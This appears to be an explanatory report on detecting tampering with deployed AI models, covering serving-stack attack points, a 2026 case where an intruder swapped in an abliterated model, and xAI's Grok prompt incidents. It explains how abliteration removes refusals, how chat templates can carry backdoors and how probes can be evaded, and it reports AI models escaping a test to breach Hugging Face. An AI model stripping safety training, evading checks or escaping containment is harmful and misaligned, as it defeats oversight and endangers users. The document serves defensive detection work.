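# Detecting and disclosing unauthorised changes to the code or weights of deployed AI models

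## How a deployed model is served and where it can be altered

A deployed AI model is one that a company runs on its own or rented machines so that other people can send it requests. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of them. Weights can't answer a request by themselves. They are part of the serving stack, which is everything that turns a request into an answer: the gateway, prompt template, tokenizer, inference engine, weights, configuration and hardware. Anyone who can alter one of these parts can alter the answers, and the service's speed and price may stay the same.

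The company that develops a model is now often not the one that runs it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Inference hosts run these models and sell access to them, each through its own endpoint, the network address where customers send requests. Routers, such as OpenRouter, pass requests on to many hosts. A customer can therefore depend on three companies for a single answer without seeing any of their machines. In November 2026 an intruder replaced the weights behind one endpoint of the host Prime Intellect for 53 hours. The replacement was an abliterated model, a copy with weights edited to make it refuse few or no requests. The template, tokenizer and configuration did not change, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*.

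### From request to answer

When a program sends a request to an open-weight model through a router, the router chooses which host will answer it. The request contains the model's name, the messages so far and some settings. By default, OpenRouter picks at random among the hosts that offer the model, with odds that depend on measured price, speed and reliability, and tries another host if the request fails, as its *Provider Routing* explains. Two customers who ask for the same model in the same minute may reach different companies, so an alteration at one host affects only some of the model's users. The router also decrypts each request before it opens a new encrypted connection to the host. The full text of the question and answer is therefore readable inside the router, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, and an unauthorised change there could send the question to a different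 model or add instructions to it.

At the host, a gateway receives the request and forwards it to a server that runs the model. Intel's *Inference Router Microservice*, for example, accepts requests at one address and passes each to a configured backend, which may be a local inference engine such as vLLM or another company's service. An unauthorised edit to the backend configuration could send customers' requests to another model while leaving the original model's files unchanged on disk.

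The system prompt comes next, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the operator of a service places before the customer's message. Someone can change it without knowing how the model works, and one added sentence can affect the answers every customer gets.

The chat template then joins the system prompt and the messages into a single text, with markers that show who wrote what. The template is a program, often written in Jinja2, that runs at every request (Fogel, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). An altered template could add hidden instructions to some requests without changing the weights. Filters that inspect the customer's input cannot detect these instructions, and Fogel's altered files passed every automated security scan on the largest platform for sharing open models.

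*BadTemplate* (2026) places the tokenizer after the template. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. An altered tokenizer could give the model different words from those the customer wrote.

The inference engine computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Anthropic's servers pick from only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A changed engine could distort the probabilities or the way it picks tokens, and again, checking the weight files would not reveal the change.

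To run a model, the engine copies the weights from storage into the memory of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more. The weights therefore exist at least twice, as files in storage and as numbers in memory, and an intruder could alter either copy. Altering them can change how the model behaves as well as what it knows. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon. This training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else, so editing them can undo it. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that fine-tuning (further training), merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact.

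The answer travels back through the tokenizer, gateway and router, any of which could rewrite it. A person reading a rewritten answer in a chat window gets a false answer. The stakes are higher for a coding agent, a program that acts on the model's replies, because those replies may contain file edits or shell commands. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) observes that a rewritten reply can change the customer's code. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that the model's provider sign each response. The signature would expose a rewrite in transit but not altered weights at the provider, whose systems would also sign the altered model's answers.

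### How an intruder gets in, and what a file check can show

Most of these alterations require control of a machine in the stack, which an insider may already have. Outsiders often gain it through remote code execution, which means running their own commands on someone else's server over a network. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes how AI models that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. They combined several flaws in the software that processes datasets to gain remote code execution, then used the credentials they found to move through internal systems. Model files can also give an attacker access, because one common format, Pickle, can run arbitrary code when someone loads an untrusted file.

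The basic defence against altered files is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. A host can record the hash of the weights when it installs them and compute it again later. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed. A match doesn't prove that the file is unchanged, because an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash. A cryptographic signature addresses this by showing that the holder of a given key approved a file with a given hash. An intruder without the key cannot make a valid signature for a different file.

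Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend using signatures to confirm that a downloaded model matches the one its developer published. But companies that take models from open repositories rarely keep records of how those models change after download, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). A hash or signature also covers only the file checked, at the moment of the check. If the host signs the weights but not the template, the template is unprotected. Neither method detects changes to weights already in GPU memory. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software a machine loaded, covers somewhat more but also has gaps.

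### Three kinds of change

A change is unauthorised if nobody with the authority to approve it has done so. The replacement at Prime Intellect is a clear example. An employee who edits a live system prompt without approval also makes an unauthorised change, even if they have permission to log in.

Authorised changes can have unintended effects. Anthropic's account of August and September 2025 describes three overlapping faults. On 5 August, some requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4 began to go to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests until a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Another faulty configuration put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. In the third case, new code for picking tokens triggered a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most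 likely token. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of a decline in its coding product to a smaller change, an instruction to keep replies short that was added to the system prompt in April 2026. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, found that two models did 3% worse on one of them, and removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

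In undisclosed substitution, the host itself serves a model other than the one it sells. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual substitutes as a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, in which each weight takes up fewer bits. Quantized copies need less memory and cost less to run. Profit is the obvious motive, though a host may also divert requests to a less busy variant when load is high. Serving a quantized copy is not undisclosed substitution if the host declares it, and OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by declared quantization.

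It is still hard to establish how common substitution is. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to well-known models. Some of the endpoints it tested gave answers that matched a different model from the one on offer. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 such resellers, which they call relays, with the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This is consistent with cost-cutting, but the sample was small and not random, and the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

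### Why outside tests cannot tell them apart

Cai and colleagues put the tester's problem formally. Let *P*<sub>spec</sub>(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *P*<sub>actual</sub>(*y* | *x*) the probability that the endpoint gives it. The tester collects answers and asks whether they are compatible with

*P*<sub>actual</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>spec</sub>(*y* | *x*) for all prompts *x*.

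If the equation does not hold, something differs, but the equation does not identify the cause. An intruder's replacement, a misrouted request and a quantized copy can all break it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a single test to detect quantization, jailbreaking, fine-tuning and full replacement. Wu and colleagues add that changed instructions, changed settings or stored old answers can also shift the results, even when the right model is in place. The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper makes the general point: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

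This may be slightly too strong. A good fingerprint can match one particular substitute, and if an endpoint stops refusing overnight while its skills stay the same, abliterated weights are a reasonable guess. But even if that guess is right, an intruder, an engineer who picked the wrong file or a host that wanted a more permissive model could have installed the same weights, and the answers would be identical. Whether the change was authorised depends on what people did and approved, which has to be established from access logs and the kind of records that a company founder recommends in TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, which cover the hash or signature, the approved configuration, every material change and who approved it.

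A clean result is also weak evidence. A host or an intruder can dilute the difference by sending only some requests to the substitute, or can recognise well-known test questions and route them to the genuine model. Some substitutes are hard to detect even when they answer every request. When Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell quantized copies from the originals, accuracy stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

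### Five moments

Five moments are enough to date a case.

- **Start:** the altered part begins to affect the service.
- **Discovery:** someone establishes that an alteration or intrusion has taken place.
- **Containment:** the altered part stops answering customers.
- **Notice to customers:** the company tells those affected.
- **Public disclosure:** an account appears that anyone can read.

Dwell time is the time from the start of an intrusion or alteration to its discovery. If an intruder spends days inside a system before changing anything, the intrusion and the alteration have separate dwell times because they start at different times.

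Discovery is the hardest of the five moments to date. Anthropic's 2025 routing error began on 5 August. Users complained within days, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. The dwell time is a few days if discovery means the first complaints, but at least three weeks if it means the point at which somebody knew there was a fault. The second definition is more useful because nobody can contain a fault they only suspect. The order of the moments can also vary. Anthropic began to deploy its fix on 4 September and published its account on 17 September, a day before the fix had fully reached customers on Amazon's platform. Companies also leave some moments out of their accounts. Prime Intellect gave the start and end of its incident to the minute, but no separate time for discovery and no date for its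 messages to customers.

### Who might notice

The host is by far the best placed to detect a change, because it can hash its files, examine memory and running processes, and read its configuration and access logs. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its systems without outside help. But a host often cannot read users' conversations. Prime Intellect does not log requests, and Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from examining the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

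The developer of an open-weight model holds the reference model, the copy known to be correct. The developer can publish hashes, signatures and sample answers for others to check against, but it cannot inspect the machines of a host that downloaded its files.

A router can compare many hosts that offer the same model. OpenRouter measures price, speed and failures. To assess quality, it checks whether the model's tool calls, which are structured requests to use other software, are well formed. An abliterated copy, meaning one altered to stop refusing requests, could pass all of these checks if it works as well as the original.

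Customers see answers, reported token counts and bills. For identical requests, five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. Either someone had added text to the request or the count was wrong, and the customer could not find out which. Customers also know how their own applications normally behave, which may be their most useful evidence. In both of Anthropic's episodes, users noticed the decline while the company's evaluations missed it.

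Outside researchers mostly have the same access as customers, but they test more patiently and use better statistics. They can do more if they have the model's files. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, for example, compares the metadata, tokenizer and weights of two models to assess whether they share an origin. They sometimes find the intrusion itself. In November 2026, researchers caught attackers who had been stealing customers' prompts from three inference hosts, and OpenRouter withdrew 125 endpoints from the group it lists as retaining no data (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026).

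## Prime Intellect, 2026: a hosted model replaced for 53 hours

Prime Intellect rents out computing power and, through its Prime Inference service, sells access to open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Most of what is known about the incident comes from security advisory PI-SA-2026-001, a notice of a few paragraphs that the company published on 19 November 2026. Nobody has said publicly who first noticed the change.

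### The timeline

Prime Intellect says the replacement lasted 53 hours and 11 minutes, from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 UTC on 10 November. An "unauthorised party" had replaced "a deployment" behind the endpoint with an abliterated copy. A deployment is one running installation of a model, and several can share an endpoint's requests. The company has not said how many deployments this endpoint had, so the copy may have answered all of the endpoint's requests or only some.

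The news report *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) adds two further times but gives no source for either. It reports that traffic began to return to the original model at 05:38 UTC on 10 November, and that the endpoint has served no requests since 03:07 UTC on 13 November, after the company took the cluster (the group of linked machines that ran the model) out of service. Both times are compatible with the advisory, since a gradual return of traffic would explain the 57 minutes between 05:38 and the official end of the replacement. If both times are right, the endpoint kept serving customers for almost three days after the replacement ended, possibly from machines that the intruder had controlled.

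| Moment | Time (UTC) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder gains access | Not disclosed | |
| Replacement starts | 8 November, 01:24 | Prime Intellect |
| Discovery | Not disclosed | |
| Traffic begins to return to the original | 10 November, 05:38 | Faisal |
| Replacement ends | 10 November, 06:35 | Prime Intellect |
| Endpoint stops serving requests | 13 November, 03:07 | Faisal |
| Notice to customers | Date not disclosed | |
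| Public advisory | 19 November | Prime Intellect |

Without a time of discovery, the dwell time can only be estimated. If staff moved the traffic back because they had found the copy, they found it within 52 hours and 14 minutes. But a routine restart could also have restored the original, in which case staff found the copy later. The dwell time of the intrusion itself is unknown, because the intruder may have been inside the cluster well before 8 November.

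### What abliteration does to a model

Prime Intellect identified the replacement as a publicly available abliterated version of the same model, so the intruder did not have to make it. ThreatDown, a security company, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers had labelled them "abliterated", "uncensored" or similar. Users downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days.

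The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times investigation, describes how journalists used a free tool called Heretic to strip the restrictions from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialised hardware. The tool's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says more than 3,500 models have been made with it.

Abliteration relies on a model's hidden state, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and updates at each layer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 40 layers and a hidden state of 5,120 numbers, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. These numbers define a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. When a model is about to refuse, this point tends to shift in a characteristic direction, and abliteration removes the model's ability to move it that way.

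In the basic version, someone runs two sets of prompts through the model, one that it refuses and one that it answers, and records the hidden states at a chosen layer. Subtracting the average for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones gives the refusal direction. Scaled to length 1, call it *r*. The next step is to edit every matrix of weights *W* whose output feeds into the hidden state:

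*W*′ = *W* − *r* *r*<sup>T</sup> *W*

For any input *x*, the part of the new output that lies along *r* is

*r*<sup>T</sup>*W*′*x* = *r*<sup>T</sup>*W**x* − (*r*<sup>T</sup>*r*)(*r*<sup>T</sup>*W**x*) = 0,

because *r*<sup>T</sup>*r* = 1. The edited matrix can no longer push the hidden state towards refusal. Its output in the other 5,119 perpendicular directions stays exactly as it was.

A model can stay capable after losing its refusals because it learns most of its facts and skills before its developer trains it to refuse. Refusal training largely teaches it when to withhold them. If the decision to refuse depends mainly on one direction, removing that direction leaves the knowledge in place. But the same direction may also carry information that the model needs for other tasks. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* mentions the risk of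 "brain damage" when a user of Heretic removes too much. Tools also differ in what they edit, and Prime Intellect has not said which public copy the intruder installed or how its maker produced it.

### What the host's tests found

Prime Intellect ran the replacement weights through five benchmarks, three for refusals and two for capability.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Original | Replacement |
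|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Requests for help with many kinds of misuse | 98 of 100 refused | 1 of 100 refused |
| StrongREJECT | Forbidden questions, written to test whether a model gives a useful harmful answer | 304 of 313 refused | 2 of 313 refused |
| HarmBench | Attempts to elicit harmful output | 198 of 240 refused | 0 of 240 refused |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | No score published | "Unaffected" |
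| τ-bench | Simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent must use tools and follow a company's rules | No score published | "Unaffected" |

In total, the original refused 600 of 653 prompts and the replacement refused 3, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The replacement refused none of the 240 HarmBench prompts, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true refusal rate of up to about 1.6%. The difference between 0% and 1.6% hardly matters for a tamper alarm.

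The capability results are harder to assess. Faisal reports that the scores were identical, but the company claimed only that the benchmarks were unaffected, and it published no numbers. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a difference of two or three percentage points could be chance, and a small loss of ability might not show. Prime Intellect also hasn't said how it identified refusals. Nor did it report how useful the replacement's answers to the harmful prompts were, which StrongREJECT is designed to measure. A model that has stopped refusing may still give poor answers. If the GPQA Diamond result is right, though, the replacement answered science questions as well as the original did.

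An agent in τ-bench often has to turn down a customer, for example when the company's rules don't allow a refund. If the copy's score really held steady, it could still refuse when its instructions required it, and had lost only the refusals that come from safety training. A business that used the endpoint for customer service might then not have noticed the change.

FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 abliterated* reports a similar pattern in another abliterated model, an altered copy of an earlier DeepSeek model. In ordinary chat, refusals fell from 95.8% of 48 test prompts to none. Both before and after the edit, every tool call named a real tool and supplied every required parameter. These are the maker's own figures from a small test, but they suggest that such a copy would pass OpenRouter's check of tool calls.

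### The proxy and the way in

The advisory contains one sentence about a proxy, a program that passes messages between two others. Prime Intellect recovered "every version of the attacker's proxy", so there was more than one, and the intruder presumably revised it while inside. The company also examined the disks and memory of every machine involved and has records of the processes the intruder ran. It found nothing in any of this that "reads or transfers request content".

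The company has not disclosed where the proxy sat, when the intruder installed it or what it was for. A proxy that forwards customers' requests has to handle their content in some sense, so it may mean that the proxy never copied the text or sent it elsewhere. Or the proxy may have carried only the intruder's own traffic.

The intruder could have overwritten the original files with the copy, or started the copy elsewhere in the cluster and used the proxy to divert requests to it. Hashing the original files would expose an overwrite but not a diversion. Either way, somebody had to bring the copy into the cluster and load it into GPU memory, and a host can monitor both. The model's 748 billion weights would take up about 374 gigabytes even at four bits each. Prime Intellect hasn't said whether it had such monitoring, whether it checked hashes, or whether any alert went off.

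How the attacker gained access is also unknown. Faisal quotes an email in which OpenRouter told its customers that "an attacker with administrative access made the swap". Administrative access would explain how someone could replace a running model, and perhaps any recorded hashes too. But the attacker could have been an outsider who had obtained an administrator's rights or someone who already held them, and Prime Intellect's phrase "unauthorised party" fits both. The company says the incident affected no keys or customer credentials, which rules out some consequences but doesn't explain how the attacker got administrative access.

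The finding that no prompts left the cluster is better supported than a bare denial, because the company describes what it examined. But an intruder with administrative access can delete files and tamper with records, a later examination of memory can show only what is still there, and "every version" can only mean every version that investigators found. No outside investigator has published a check of the finding.

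Prime Intellect has not suggested a motive. The intruder may have wanted to use a large unrestricted model without paying for the hardware. Criminals do use such models. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that Railway, an application hosting company, said it had evidence that the attacker in an October 2026 break-in used abliterated models. Railway did not publish that evidence, and nobody has reported a link between the two incidents. A prank or a demonstration fits the known facts about Prime Intellect equally well.

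### Five refused prompts as an alarm

A customer or a router could have caught this replacement with very few requests. Suppose that a tester keeps five fixed prompts, each of which the original refuses 98% of the time, and sends them to the endpoint once an hour. The original answers any one of them with probability 0.02. If the five results are independent, the chance that it answers all of them is

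0.02<sup>5</sup> = 3.2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>,

or about 3 in a billion. The replacement refused 1 of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts, so take its chance of answering as 0.99. It answers all five with probability

0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.951.

Five answers out of five are therefore about 300 million times more likely to come from the replacement than from the original. An alarm that requires all five would miss the replacement in one run out of 20. An alarm that requires at least four would miss it in about 1 run in 1,000, and the original would set it off only once in 1.3 million runs, or about 145 years of hourly checks. On these assumptions, the first or second check after 01:24 on 8 November would almost certainly have exposed the change.

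The tiny false-alarm rate depends heavily on the five results being independent. Anything that affects all five prompts at once, such as an approved change to the system prompt, breaks this assumption, and so does using five near-copies of the same prompt. In the worst case the five results always agree, and the original model answers all five prompts 2% of the time. An hourly check would then raise a false alarm about every two days. Using prompts on unrelated subjects reduces the problem, and a tester can send the same prompts to another host or to a reference model before concluding that anyone has tampered with the endpoint.

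The tester should also send each candidate prompt to a reference model many times and keep only those it reliably refuses. A model that refuses 98 of 100 prompts might always answer the other two, rather than refusing each prompt 98% of the time. The original model answered 42 of those 240 HarmBench prompts. Without this screening, five drawn at random would all come from the 42 about once in 7,500 draws, or more than once a year at one draw an hour. It also makes sense to choose prompts whose answers would do little harm.

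The probes also have to reach the host under test and not another one behind the same router. If the replacement was one of two deployments that shared the endpoint's traffic equally, each prompt would have had only about a 50% chance of getting an answer. The four-out-of-five alarm would then go off in about one run in five, which is still often enough to make detection within 53 hourly runs nearly certain.

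The probe's greater weakness is that it tests only whether the model still refuses. A backdoored model, which behaves normally until a particular word or phrase triggers it, would refuse all five prompts as the original does. So would a copy that writes subtly flawed code but keeps its safety training. An intruder with a proxy could also forward the fixed prompts to the genuine model. Detecting changes that don't affect refusals requires other methods, such as statistically comparing many ordinary outputs with those of a reference model.

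Even when the probe detects missing refusals, the model may have been changed in other ways too. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese news summary, reports that a security researcher named Düzgün scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five "uncensored" models. One of them, an abliterated model published on 14 November 2026, had malicious code hidden after the end of its model data. The code stayed dormant until 26 November, when the publisher updated the chat template so that applications loading the file would run it. The same five prompts would have given the same results before and after that update. These files were not involved in the Prime Intellect incident, since they appeared after it and the intruder there did not change the chat template, but they give customers a reason to want to know which public copy had been answering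 their prompts.

### How customers found out

According to Faisal, the incident became known through OpenRouter, which had been sending customers' requests to the endpoint. OpenRouter emailed the affected customers, and one of them, a developer known as Theo who works on the chat application T3 Chat, posted the email publicly. Prime Intellect's own notice followed on 19 November, nine days after the replacement ended. Faisal doesn't date the email or the post, and it isn't clear whether OpenRouter detected the change itself or passed on a warning from the host.

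Prime Intellect says it has contacted all affected customers. But a host may know only the router as its customer, and the router may know only the company that built an application. The application's users would have depended on that company to tell them.

The company advised customers who depended on the model's refusals to review the outputs they had received during the 53 hours. Prime Intellect does not log requests, so only customers who had kept their outputs could do this, and they would also need to know which host had produced each one. Without logs, the company probably can't tell how many harmful answers the replacement gave. It should be able to say how many requests the replacement handled, since a host that charges by the token has to count tokens even if it keeps no text, but it has not published that figure.

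The advisory is public, but its page is marked to be left out of search results, so a customer who searches for the model's name may not find it. Prime Intellect promised to update the advisory if its assessment changed. On 23 November Faisal reported that the investigation was still open and that the company had not disclosed the access route or the volume of traffic. No later account has included either detail.

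OpenRouter published its own security notice, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), on 22 November, about the prompt thefts at other hosts. It links to announcements by Novita, Phala and Together and does not mention Prime Intellect. OpenRouter promises to run the researchers' tests continuously and to look for hosts that forward requests to third parties. These checks would help against prompt theft, but they would probably not have caught an abliterated model that ran inside the host's own cluster and sent nothing out.

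## xAI's Grok, 2025: instructions changed by an insider

Altering Grok took a few sentences of English, whereas the intruder at Prime Intellect had to load a whole second model. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where users can mention @grok in a post and get a public reply. Three times in 2025, the chatbot received instructions that xAI later disowned. In February the company blamed an employee, in May an unnamed person who had bypassed code review, and in July a faulty update.

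### February: an instruction that users could read

In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without approval, according to techyes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*, a copy of a report in The Verge. xAI removed the line. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes a post, later deleted by Babuschkin, that seems to be about this change. Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the edit would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it, and that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them.

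On this account, one person could change the bot's answers for everyone, and users caught the change because they could read the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after the line was removed. In tests in April, the earlier criticism was gone, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some adjustment on the servers, but an ordinary model update or different search results could have had the same effect.

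### May: replies about South Africa

On 14 May, people who asked Grok about a baseball player's salary, a streaming service's name or a picture of a dog got answers about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of a racial extermination campaign. Courts, journalists and human rights groups dispute this claim. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the replies that day, and CNBC reproduced them. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone then deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, so outsiders had to rely largely on screenshots.

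xAI left reporters' questions unanswered for more than a day and then posted a statement on the evening of 15 May, which VentureBeat reprints. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company's code review for prompt changes "was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) appeared at 04:50 UTC on 16 May, so xAI published its account less than 43 hours after the change. That is quick, but the statement gave no time for discovery or for the repair.

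xAI also did not say who made the edit, what the new text was or how it got past review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved. xAI's promise to make sure that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review" suggests that an employee was responsible, though the company never said so directly.

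A supposed copy of the added text, produced by Grok itself, circulated at the time. It told Grok to treat the genocide narrative as real and to work it into replies "even if the query is unrelated". This fits what users saw, but AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* warns that the model may have made it up. Grok can also search X, so it could have assembled an explanation from users' guesses. The same doubts apply to a reply in which Grok blamed a "rogue employee". Some people suspected that the instruction had entered through a connected tool, with the prompt itself unchanged.

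Many observers doubted that the person responsible was a junior employee acting alone. The day before the change, Musk had shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses in South Africa each stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* names Musk as a suspect on these grounds, but concedes that there is no proof and that workers may have wanted to please him. If someone with authority over the bot had ordered the edit, it could still have bypassed code review but would be harder to call unauthorised. xAI has not published the record of which account made the edit or the messages that preceded it, which would probably show whether anyone ordered it.

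### July: an update with the same appearance

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update to upstream code, which runs before a request reaches the model. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The web page *groks instructies*, which reproduces xAI's full statement, gives 3:13 p.m. on 8 July as the time xAI disabled the bot, consistent with that duration.

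The update had added old instructions to the prompt. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the text and checking whether the behaviour went away. It blamed three instructions: not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A bot with these instructions tended to join in when a thread already contained hate speech. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault and that no other service using it was affected.

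xAI did not call this update unauthorised, and presumably somebody had approved it. To people on X it looked much like the May case. In both, the bot's behaviour changed overnight, and in both, xAI's explanation was extra instructions. xAI has not released its approval and deployment records, so outsiders have only the company's word that one was an insider's edit and the other a botched release.

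July also has a rival explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a collection of his notes, Willison's first guess was that the problem came from this line and another telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. He also relays Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models this far. If Bicking is right, weak safety training was part of the cause, whichever lines triggered the behaviour.

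Outsiders could have tested these explanations against each other. xAI sells access to Grok models, so a researcher could have sent saved threads from X to the same model with the published prompt alone, with the old instructions alone, and with both. If only the old instructions had produced the extremist replies, xAI's account would be much stronger. The test would be imperfect, because xAI also adds its own text before requests from paying developers.

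### Controls against an insider

A company that keeps its prompts in a code repository usually changes them in stages. An engineer submits an edit, called a commit, and a colleague reviews it. The edit then joins the main branch, the version intended for use, and a program copies that version to the live servers. Someone can bypass review at any of these stages, and xAI has not disclosed where its process failed in May.

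**Two-person approval** means that nobody can approve their own edit. Approval should lapse if the author changes the text afterwards, since otherwise they could get a harmless draft approved and then deploy a different text. The rule fails if two people collude, or if a reviewer is afraid to reject a superior's edit.

Making the main branch a **protected branch** enforces the rule, because the repository then rejects any commit to it that lacks the required approvals. Without this setting, anyone with write access can skip review. Administrators can usually turn the protection off, so doing that should trigger an alert.

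Signing commits with each engineer's own key makes it hard to submit an edit under a colleague's name, but it doesn't stop an engineer from signing a bad edit.

All three protect only the repository. If the live bot reads its prompt from a database or an administration page, an engineer with access can change the text there in seconds. **Deployment only from reviewed code** prevents this because the servers accept a prompt only from the automated process that copies the protected branch, and no individual can write to the live setting. Most companies keep an emergency override for outages. An insider would probably try the override first, so using it should immediately alert several people.

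Logs of engineers' actions belong in a separate system run by other staff, so that the engineers can't alter or delete the entries. The logs don't prevent an edit, but they make it possible to establish who made it, and they could provide evidence for a public account like xAI's.

The last control is an **alert on differences between the approved and the running configuration**. A program regularly compares the hash of the prompt in use with the hash of the approved prompt. If it ran every five minutes, it would have flagged a 3:15 a.m. edit by 3:20, however the editor made it, unless the editor could also change the approved hash.

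It matters which text the program hashes. Grok's published prompt is a template with switches, for example for web search and for memory of earlier conversations. The text that reaches the model is roughly

*P* = *f*(*T*, *v*) + *A*,

where *T* is the template, *v* the settings for this request, *f* the code that fills in the template, and *A* anything that other code appends. A check that *T* still has its approved hash would probably have passed throughout the July episode, because the trouble was in *A*. A better check hashes *P* itself, just before it enters the model, for a fixed set of test values of *v*. With two on-off switches that means four test prompts. Reviewers of any code update should also see *P* before and after the change. In July they would have seen about a dozen unexpected lines.

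### How xAI's three remedies held up

xAI promised in May to publish its prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The July episode is a fair test of the monitoring team, if it existed by then. xAI said only that it noticed the bad replies on "the morning of July 8", which could be up to 13 hours after the update went live. If staff noticed before noon, they left the bot running for more than three hours afterwards. A team working day and night should not take that long to respond to a bot that is praising Hitler in public, although some delay is understandable because a few offensive replies don't prove a system fault and disabling the bot affects everyone.

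The extra review is harder to assess. A rule about prompt edits would not have stopped the July update, because the fault came from code that revived old text. xAI described thorough testing before release but did not disclose whether this update had gone through it. In the same statement, it said it had since added monitoring systems and further pre-release steps. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2026) names insider threats and lists role-based access controls. These measures mostly address theft of the weights, and the framework doesn't specify who may change a prompt or who must approve the change.

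xAI did publish its prompts, starting in May 2025. In isaacfrond's thread *X Reveals Grok System Prompt* on the forum Hacker News, a commenter noted five days later that the repository held a single commit, with no history of the South Africa edit. Readers could therefore see the restored prompt but not the alteration. In July, Willison found that a line xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies was nowhere in the published history. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and should have it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Later that month xAI did publish two prompt changes for its new model, Grok 4, soon after making them.

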